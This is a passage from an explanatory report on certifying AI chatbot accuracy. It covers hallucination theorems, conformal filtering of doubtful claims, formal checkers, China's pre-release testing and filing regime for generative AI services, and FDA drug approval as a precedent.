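A mathematical proof would avoid sampling. Researchers have proved that a small, 300-neuron network for avoiding aircraft collisions obeys certain safety rules for every input in a given range. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Proof software can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow.

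Levy and Perl put the practical limit for such proofs at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a modern language model. An exact method they describe took hours on the collision networks and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. These proofs also require access to the model's internal numbers, which many companies keep secret.

Better algorithms may raise the limit, but people will still have to specify what to prove. A computer can check whether a network's outputs follow a rule such as "if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, advise a turn." To check that every answer is true, it would need a complete, up-to-date formal description of the facts.

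### What a certificate could say

That leaves sampling. Besides the language and the type of question, a truthful certificate would have to state how and when the tester drew the sample, how many attempts the model had and how confident the tester is. For a model that made ten errors, it might read:

> We tested version 4.2 of this model once, in English and without web search, on 1,000 short factual questions drawn at random from users' opening messages in September 2026. It answered 10 of them wrong, so we are 95% confident that its error rate on such questions, asked in good faith at that time, was below 1.7%.

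Someone reading a chatbot's reply could not tell from that sentence whether the reply was wrong. If people asked a billion such questions a day, an error rate just under the bound would mean nearly 17 million wrong answers a day.

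## Errors that remain, and checks on each answer

No test could show that a model makes zero errors, because even a perfect score gives only an upper bound on the error rate. A regulator who set the pass mark at zero errors to avoid 17 million wrong answers a day would also push developers to make their models less useful.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It assigns 99.9% confidence to its answers to 500 of them, 95% to 300 and 60% to 200, and these confidence levels are accurate. If it answers everything, it will make about 96 errors. It can guarantee no errors only by answering nothing. If it answers only the 500 questions with the highest confidence, it will withhold about 405 correct answers and still have a 39% chance of making at least one error.

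### Facts that appear only once

Some errors follow from the way models learn. Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model that imitates the text it has seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower limit on how often such a model will state falsehoods about "arbitrary facts", which no rule determines. An example is what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic.

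The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 birds belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20%. Species seen only once suggest there are others she hasn't seen yet.

The same reasoning applies to text. If 20% of the arbitrary facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the arbitrary facts in fresh text will be new to the model. A calibrated model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text, so about 20% of its statements of this kind will also be new. Nearly all of these new statements will be false, because the training data gives no basis for telling which are true and there are far more false possibilities than true ones.

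In their simplest version of the result, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - C - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *M* is the share of facts that appear once, *C* measures how far the model is from perfect calibration, *F* is the number of true facts, *H* is the number of possible falsehoods and *n* is the number of training documents. For example, a training set might contain a million documents that each state one fact, 200,000 of which appear nowhere else. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact and the model is perfectly calibrated, the limit is 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3%.

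The limit varies with the type of fact. In a hypothetical example from Kalai and Vempala, half of all posts about who ate what, and where, appear only once, so a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements on the subject. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models have often done so anyway, possibly because they were too small to store all their training data.

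The proof assumes error-free training data, at most one fact per document and a model that writes without a prompt. The 19.3% is therefore a share of the arbitrary facts that the model states unprompted, not the share of users' questions that it gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers train base models further before release, which can reduce false statements but worsen calibration. OpenAI's figures show that GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice exam got worse after this further training.

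### Recognising a true statement

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They did this by comparing two tasks, producing a correct statement and recognising one. For the recognition task, they imagine an exam in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model counts as calling a statement valid if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, they prove that

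$$\text{error rate in producing statements} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in recognising them}$$

An example with birthdays shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the training data has no information about the birthdays of 20% of people. For those people, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so its best policy in the exam is to reject every date. It then misjudges only the true statements about them, and since half the exam's statements are true, its error rate is 10%. If it has to produce a date for them instead, it will almost always be wrong, and its error rate across all people will be about 20%.

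Anything that makes it hard for a model to recognise true statements also causes errors in what it writes. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no information about whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time when both are equally common. A more recent model, DeepSeek-V3, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, though the word has only one. DeepSeek's R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. Developers can fix errors like these by building a better model, but even a better model can't supply a birthday that its training data never mentioned.

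A model could decline to answer, but most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They didn't measure how many of today's errors this scoring causes.

### What the inevitability theorem proves

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion, that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models. The proof concerns a simplified world in which every possible input has exactly one correct output. In this world, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, it still gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

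The proof is a version of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It uses a table with every model, at every stage of its training, listed down the side and every possible prompt along the top. The correct answer to the first prompt is defined as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second prompt as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model in the table is then wrong at least once. If each correct answer is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

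The theorem covers any model that a computer can run, whatever its design or training data. It shows that for any given model, there is some possible set of correct answers that the model would fail to reproduce. But the proof constructs that set to contradict the models, so it needn't match the correct answers in our world. The theorem also gives no error rate. A model that went wrong only on prompts longer than a million characters would be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but hardly any user would notice.

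*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply mathematically. It accepts that the set of errors is infinite but shows that their probability can be negligible with enough good training data. This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's limit, because there is not enough data about facts that appear only once, and a developer can't collect more text about, for example, a lunch that one person mentioned in one post.

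Xu and colleagues identify some tasks that real models fail, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. There are more than a billion such strings at 30 letters, and the number doubles with each extra letter. The researchers concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their main theorem does not apply to systems that consult outside knowledge.

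Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Much of the disagreement is about whether that reply counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as valid.

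Other theorems concern models that learn from text alone. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several, including a 2024 proof that a model cannot learn to avoid hallucination from its training data alone. Another, by Banerjee and colleagues, links a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The results most relevant to a pass mark are by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. As Kalai and colleagues summarise them, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A regulator can therefore have a system that states no falsehoods, such as the database and calculator, but it would be a poor replacement for a chatbot.

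### Deleting doubtful claims

A more modest aim is to limit how many answers contain a false claim by removing doubtful claims before the user sees them. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses checked examples to set a cut-off. The procedure has five steps.

1. Software splits an answer into separate claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this.
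2. It gives each claim a confidence score. Their best method asked GPT-4 the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers repeated the claim.
3. People check every claim in a set of example answers. For each example, they find the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims.
4. The tester sorts these cut-offs and chooses one high enough for the error target.
5. From then on, the software deletes every claim that does not score above the chosen cut-off and joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

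Suppose one example contains five claims with scores of 95, 80, 62, 55 and 30 out of 100, and the checkers find that those scoring 62 and 30 are false. The lowest safe cut-off is 62, which removes both false claims and the true one that scored 55. An example with no false claims has a safe cut-off of zero.

Now suppose there are 99 checked examples and the target is that no more than 10% of answers should contain a false claim. With *n* examples and an error target *α*, the rule is to sort the safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position

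$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the 90th cut-off is 78, the software will delete every claim that scores 78 or less.

The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the 99 examples. The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown but equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions when added to the sorted list. There is therefore a 90% chance that it falls in one of the lowest 90 positions, and in that case a cut-off of 78 removes every false claim in the answer.

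The guarantee holds for any model and any scoring method. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, but the software would then have to delete nearly everything. A stricter target requires more checked answers. With 99, the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is 1%, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires at least 999.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that a tester might have drawn. For a particular set, the true figure would typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. A certifier who wanted to be confident of at least 90% would need a higher cut-off or more examples.

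### How much text is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier checks by crowd workers. Only about 25% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims raised that share by about the same amount.

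Filtering can also change what an answer is about. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed a blues singer, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. The filtered answer mentioned only the singer. Even if every remaining sentence were true, someone who wanted to know about the football player would get an answer about the wrong man.

The losses were greater in a larger study of medical questions. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered answers from GPT-3.5 with the same 10% target. Using Mohri and Hashimoto's scores, they kept an average of 24% of the claims. They kept 39% with a combination of four scores that they tuned to keep as much text as possible.

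They also tried varying the guarantee between answers. Their software chose a confidence level for each question so that it could usually keep at least 70% of the claims, and reported that level to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual results well. A user could decide how far to trust such an answer, but a regulator that required 90% confidence would reject it.

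These experiments used models that companies have since replaced. A newer model makes fewer false claims, so a filter would have less to remove. If it repeated its remaining errors with confidence, they would be harder for a filter to find.

### What the filter does not guarantee

The guarantee holds on average across questions. Cherian and colleagues found that Mohri and Hashimoto's filter failed more often on biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. Cherian and colleagues' version can keep the error rate steady across groups that the tester names in advance, such as medical topics. It does this for the least-read pages by deleting more of the text.

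A claim also counts as "factual" whenever the checker accepts it. To label thousands of medical claims cheaply, Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each one agreed with a reference answer, and another model had written many of those answers. If a reference answer contained a mistake, the filter would have learned to accept the same mistake.

The new questions and answers must also resemble the checked ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and filtered answers from a different model. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share fell sharply. Adding similar false claims to the checked examples restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers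 empty. A developer who updated a model would therefore need a new set of checked answers before renewing the guarantee.

The method counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers are not empty after filtering, and how many still contain enough to answer the question. Without those two figures, a certificate could make a filter look excellent even if it had deleted most of what users asked for.

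*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that developers usually use a language model to join the remaining claims into readable prose, and that this model can add new false claims after the check. The paper proposes controlling how the model generates the original answer, so that no repair is necessary.

With a 10% target, up to one filtered answer in ten still contains a false claim, and the reader isn't told which. Filtering also adds computing costs, because the software has to score every claim in every answer. These costs can be small. Chen and colleagues found that a compact program that checks whether a document supports a claim did as well as language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

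### Retrieval and citations

That program needs a document to compare the claim with. Products that use retrieval-augmented generation already have one, because they search for pages and add them to the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its prompt, because software can compare each answer with the document and discard any that doesn't match. A fact that appeared only once in the training data is also no longer a problem if the search finds a page that states it.

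Chen and colleagues found that giving models documents consistently improved their answers. With the right Wikipedia page, a model of only 4 billion parameters wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did with the same help. But the experiment assumed that the search always found a page containing the answer. When a real search fails, the model may guess, and Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary marking still rewards guessing. Retrieval also doesn't help much with miscounted letters or faulty reasoning, and the best system in Fan and colleagues' test still made unsupported claims even with web search.

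*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system for official decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. A language model drafts the argument, and separate software rejects the draft unless every claim links to evidence from an approved source or carries a label that sends it to a person for approval. This rule is strict and easy to audit, but it doesn't guarantee that a linked claim is true. For example, a statement about an applicant's current income could pass with a link to a payslip from the wrong year. The paper gives worked examples but does not measure how often the system would be wrong.

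Citations do make an answer easier to check, but only for readers who click through, and many don't.

### Answers that a program can check

In a few fields, a program can check an answer completely. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. The author has to write the proof in a formal language, which lets the program check it without anyone judging whether it sounds plausible.

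With a checker like this, an unreliable model can be part of a reliable system. Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, proves a simple version of this for AI-written code. If the checker never accepts code that breaks the specification, and the system releases only code the checker accepts, then all released code meets the specification, however often the model fails. The model can also keep trying, and if each attempt has at least a 20% chance of success whatever happened before, the chance of 20 failures in a row is at most about 1%.

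This guarantee is only as good as the specification. One of Priami's examples is a program that sorts a list. If the specification asks only for a sorted result, the checker will accept a program that also overwrites the original list, which somebody may need. A strict checker may also reject some correct programs. Running a program on test cases gives weaker assurance than a proof, because the program can still fail on a case nobody tried.

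Mathematical proofs have the same weak point. Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps, but if the wrong sign were in the theorem's statement, Lean could accept a valid proof of something the author never meant to claim. So a mathematician still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such checker. A program can confirm a sum, run code or look up whether a court case exists, but it can't confirm that a tenant should sign a lease or that an account of a war is fair. A product that handled both kinds of request could mark the parts of a reply that a checker had passed. A regulator could then require zero errors in those parts, measured against their specifications, and set a different standard for the rest.

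## How China tests generative services before release

In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed requiring everything a generative AI service produced to be "true and accurate". Under the final version, published three months later, companies need only take effective steps towards accuracy. Chinese authorities then built a testing scheme that mainly covers risks other than inaccuracy, and more than a thousand services have gone through it.

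### From a guarantee to an effort

The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covered services that generate text, images, audio, video or code for the public in mainland China. It made no exception for fiction and allowed no error rate. The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023.

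| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Faulty output after launch | Providers must retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to stop any output that breaks the rules from recurring | Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities |
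| Assessment before launch | All generative services for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty, and suspension or termination | Penalties under other laws; otherwise warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

Under the draft, a false statement would itself have broken the rules, so a company could have been required to fix its model within three months each time a user reported a wrong date. In the final rules, the duty to correct a model covers only illegal content, and a wrong date is usually legal. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. A provider now breaks the accuracy rule only if it fails to work on making its answers accurate.

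Part of the reason was technical. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, report that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of training data, since so much of it comes from the open internet. MERICS, a German research institute, mentions similar objections from Chinese AI experts in its commentary *China's censors back down on generative AI*. The objections were mainly to the clause on training data, but they also bear on the clause on output, since a company can hardly guarantee what its model writes if it can't vouch for the training data.

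Competition was probably at least as important. MERICS notes that US export controls had made it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips since October 2022, just as the government was counting on AI for economic growth. In Sixth Tone's *China Unveils New Rules for AI Content, Softens Earlier Stance*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the softer rules to months of debate among academics and industry insiders, and to economic considerations. Sun and Zeng think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime influenced the text. Six other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry, joined the CAC in issuing the rules. These explanations are outsiders' inferences, but they fit with each other and with the provisions on promoting innovation that the agencies added.

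### The test, step by step

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but don't describe one. TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity standards, set out requirements in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). A national standard followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction says that it supports the official filing process, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it.

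The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or spreading obscenity or false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to certain sensitive services. The main test of a service's output has six steps.

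1. The provider prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language and type of output the service offers. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks about core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14.
2. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and people check the answers. The qualified rate is the share of answers that contain none of the 31 risks, and it must be at least 90%.
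3. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions for a check by software, which uses keyword lists and classification models. The qualified rate must again be at least 90%.
4. From a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the service ought to refuse, testers draw at least 300. The service must refuse at least 95% of them.
5. From another bank of at least 500 questions that the service ought to answer, they also draw at least 300. It may refuse no more than 5% of these.
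6. The provider updates all the question banks at least once a month, and assesses the service again after any important update to the model.

Step 5 complements step 4 by catching services that refuse too much. A service that refused every request would produce almost no risky content and easily pass steps 2 to 4, but it would fail step 5. This is a practical answer to the problem Kalai and colleagues raised about models that always say "I don't know". The questions in step 5 must cover subjects including China's political system, history, geography, customs and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't pass by blocking whole topics. However, testers count only refusals in this step, so a service could give wrong answers and still pass.

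The 90% mark is only an approximate test of a service's true qualified rate. If 900 of 1,000 answers pass, the 95% confidence interval for that rate on similar questions runs from about 88% to 92%. A service with a true rate of 88% would have about a 3% chance of passing, and one at exactly 90% would have a roughly even chance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, a regulator would have to require about 916 passes.

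A single average also lets a service pass despite doing very badly on a few risks. Suppose a provider writes the minimum of 50 questions on each of four risks, and its service fails all 200 but no others. The service would score 90% on the full bank of 2,000 and pass, even if one of the four risks was the promotion of terrorism. The refusal test in step 4 would probably catch some of these failures, though it can include as few as 20 questions on each risk. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but 50 questions are too few to set one with any precision.

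These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the testers choose questions to bring out particular risks. A 10% failure rate in the test doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers is dangerous. The provider may also have trained the service for the test. The standard recommends that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again, and its rules on the assessment banks don't require questions that the model has never seen. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

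### Where accuracy fits in

The standard requires providers to take technical measures to bring output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors. A reviewer checks this by looking for accuracy requirements and technical measures in the provider's documents, and doesn't have to measure how many answers are wrong.

Gross inaccuracy is also one of the 31 risks, but the standard ties it to services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling, financial information and automatic control. To count, the content must be "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception. Telling a patient that antibiotics cure flu would probably qualify, but getting the year of a treaty wrong probably would not.

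The question bank needs only 20 questions on this risk. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a medical chatbot could give dangerously wrong answers to all 20 and still have a qualified rate of 99%, provided it passed everything else. A random draw of 1,000 questions would include about ten of the 20, which again gives about 99%. If all 20 were drawn, the rate would be 98%, far above the pass mark. Even answering all 20 correctly would be weak evidence of accuracy, because that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

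Some false statements fall under other risks. An invented accusation of sexual harassment, like those Meta's chatbot made against New York legislators, would count as defamation. The standard divides defamation into two risks, harm to reputation and harm to honour, and requires at least 20 questions on each. A fabricated report of a bank collapse could count as false and harmful information, which needs at least 50 questions. In a test with the minimum number of questions, a service that failed every question on defamation, harmful falsehoods and gross inaccuracy would fail only 110 of 2,000 and still score 94.5%. An error that harms nobody in particular, such as a made-up book reference, may not count at all.

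"Mainstream perception" is also an odd measure of truth. It lets a reviewer reject fringe claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips, without commissioning a study. But a widely held belief can be wrong, and a service could lose marks for reporting new evidence against it.

### Filing in practice

Under Chinese law, a provider carries out an assessment and completes a "filing", which in practice works much like a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* distinguishes this filing from China's older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. Filing a large generative model is much harder and involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities. The Interim Measures limit assessment to services that can influence public opinion, but ChinaTalk finds that this generally includes every public chatbot and image generator.

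The provider is responsible for the first assessment. Under the 2024 requirements, it could do this itself or hire an outside agency, and it had to mark each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and submit a report. Officials then run their own tests. According to a July 2024 Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, the CAC required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others to take part in a review. Officials put batches of questions to each model, many about politically sensitive subjects. According to Marketing-Interactive's summary of the same report, local CAC officials do this testing and also review the training data and safety processes.

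Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the standard's minimum of 2,000. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A large company can pay people to write and check these questions, but at a start-up the work may take up much of a small team's time.

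A company can also fail without learning why. One company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model failed the first round for unknown reasons and passed the second after months of "guessing and adjusting". Examiners have good reasons to keep the questions secret, but they could still tell a company which of the 31 risks caused its failure.

Filing seems to have become faster. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing officials credited one-on-one guidance for companies with cutting the average time to two months. The city had completed 216 filings by then, more than any other city. The two-month average comes from a press conference promoting Beijing's digital economy, and it gives little indication of how long the slowest applications take or how filing works elsewhere.

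The latest national totals are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. Providers had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. Providers therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The notice doesn't include the number of failed or abandoned applications, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate from it.

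A further 955 applications had only been registered with local branches of the CAC, which is enough when an app or feature simply calls a model that someone else has already filed. This spares small companies the full process and saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. It also leaves a gap in checking accuracy, because a medical app built on a general chatbot's model may need only registration, even though the standard treats gross inaccuracy as a risk mainly in services like medical information.

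Every app or feature on the market must display the name of the filed model it uses and its filing or registration number. Users can then check that a service has been through the process, but not whether its answers are reliable.

### Updates and enforcement

The standard leaves it to the provider to reassess a service after an important update, and its section on updates doesn't define "important". The CAC's notice records a change to the filed details of only one service in September and October 2026. Chinese companies almost certainly updated far more than one model in those two months, so most updates evidently don't lead to a new entry in the public register. This makes the scheme workable for companies that release new versions every few weeks, but the version people use may differ considerably from the one officials tested.

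CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in the introduction to its translation of the standard that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The authorities do act after release. In the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July 2026 newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree. Even by the end of October, only 2,200 services and applications had completed filing or registration. If the two counts define a product similarly, most of the offending products had never been through that process.

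China can control foreign services more easily than most countries can. The Interim Measures let the CAC ask other agencies to take technical measures against an overseas service that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking it. OpenAI also doesn't accept registrations from mainland China, but Sun and Zeng note that ChatGPT logins were on sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, soon after the chatbot's release.

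### Lenient regulation or an ideological exam

Defenders of the scheme can point to its limited scope. The Interim Measures exempt research and any generative AI that a company or institute doesn't offer to the public. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who later helped draft the 2024 requirements, told Sixth Tone that this focus on public services showed an intention to supervise effectively. MERICS saw little danger that the rules would stifle innovation, and argued that Chinese regulators also worry about scams, addiction and AI-written drug prescriptions. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, Zhang attributes the weaker accuracy rule to the state's ambitions for the industry. Filings have grown rapidly since then, which suggests that companies can tolerate the test, although the filings exclude products that companies never tried to release.

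Critics see the pre-release test as a form of censorship. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, the rules that Beijing formalised in November 2025 require chatbots to pass an ideological test before they go public. CSET's introduction to the 2024 requirements is more measured, noting that many of the listed risks, such as bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots were asked questions in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three kept strictly to official narratives on the political system and China's territorial claims, and some of the censorship happened in real time.

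The critics' objection concerns accuracy as well as politics, because a true answer can fail this test. A factual account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably count as harming the national image, while a refusal or an evasive answer would pass. Models developed in China refuse political questions more often than foreign models do, and they give more inaccurate answers to them. The difference is smaller on less sensitive subjects. The test isn't the only cause, since the models also learn from Chinese text that censors have already filtered, but it gives developers an incentive to keep the difference.

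Another country could borrow the paired refusal tests, the monthly updates and the lighter route for apps built on an approved model, but with a different list of risks. It would still have to design an accuracy test. It would also need to tell a rejected company what its model got wrong, especially if the company could challenge the decision in court.

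## Drug and medical device approval as precedents

People who want AI models approved before release often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices. An accuracy certifier would have to set standards, demand evidence and refuse products that fall short, as the FDA has done for decades. But each FDA approval covers something much narrower than a chatbot.

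### What a drug approval covers

The FDA approves a particular drug at stated doses for a stated condition. For example, it approved sildenafil as Viagra for erectile dysfunction and separately, at a different dose, as Revatio for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The drug's maker had to run new trials for the second use, even though the FDA had already approved it for the first.

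The usual evidence for approving a drug is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign patients by chance to receive the new drug or an alternative, such as a placebo, and compare the two groups on an outcome they chose in advance. Because the assignment was random, the drug probably caused any large difference between the groups. The FDA then weighs the benefits against the risks. It can approve a cancer drug that makes most patients vomit if the drug lengthens their lives enough. Many people who take an approved drug get no benefit from it, so drug approval is a poor model for promising that a product will rarely fail.

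### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs that contained ethanol.

In 1938, Congress gave the FDA power to check the safety of new drugs. As the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Amendments in 1962 reversed this default. The FDA had 180 days to review an application, or longer if needed, and the application could not take effect until the agency approved it. An approval rule for AI also needs a default. An understaffed agency will let bad models through if applications are approved automatically, and will hold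 up good ones if they aren't. India's March 2024 advisory didn't specify a default.

According to the FDA's summary, the 1962 law also required companies to have substantial evidence that a drug worked for the condition they marketed it for, as well as evidence of safety. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. But the FDA had never approved thalidomide for sale in the United States, and proof of efficacy would not have exposed the danger, because the drug did help people sleep.

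Under the new requirement, the FDA commissioned the National Academy of Sciences in 1966 to review the more than 3,000 drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Nearly 40% turned out to be ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades without noticing, probably because many patients get better anyway. This history strongly supports testing before sale, and chatbot users are just as badly placed as those doctors were to notice failures.

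### The price of the evidence

For drugs the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012, the main trials for each approved use enrolled a median of 760 patients in total, according to *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing, Aminawung and colleagues, 2014). Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimated the median cost of a single trial of this kind at $19 million. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) estimated the cost of developing a new drug at roughly $1 billion, including the money lost on failed drugs and the cost of capital. The trials usually take years, and the FDA then aims to complete a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application.

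A drug company can recover these costs because a patent keeps competitors away for years, but an AI developer may replace a model before a ten-month review would finish.

In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay critical of the agency, calls the paper the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year before the law to 16 a year after it, far below his prediction. He concluded that patients had lost much more by missing out on new drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

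That conclusion is open to doubt. If nearly 40% of the older drugs didn't work, some of the drugs that never reached the market would have been no loss, and the thalidomide disaster would probably have made companies more cautious whatever the law required. Peltzman's worry is still reasonable. Officials who approve a harmful drug can expect a public inquiry, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delay.

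### What approval leaves open

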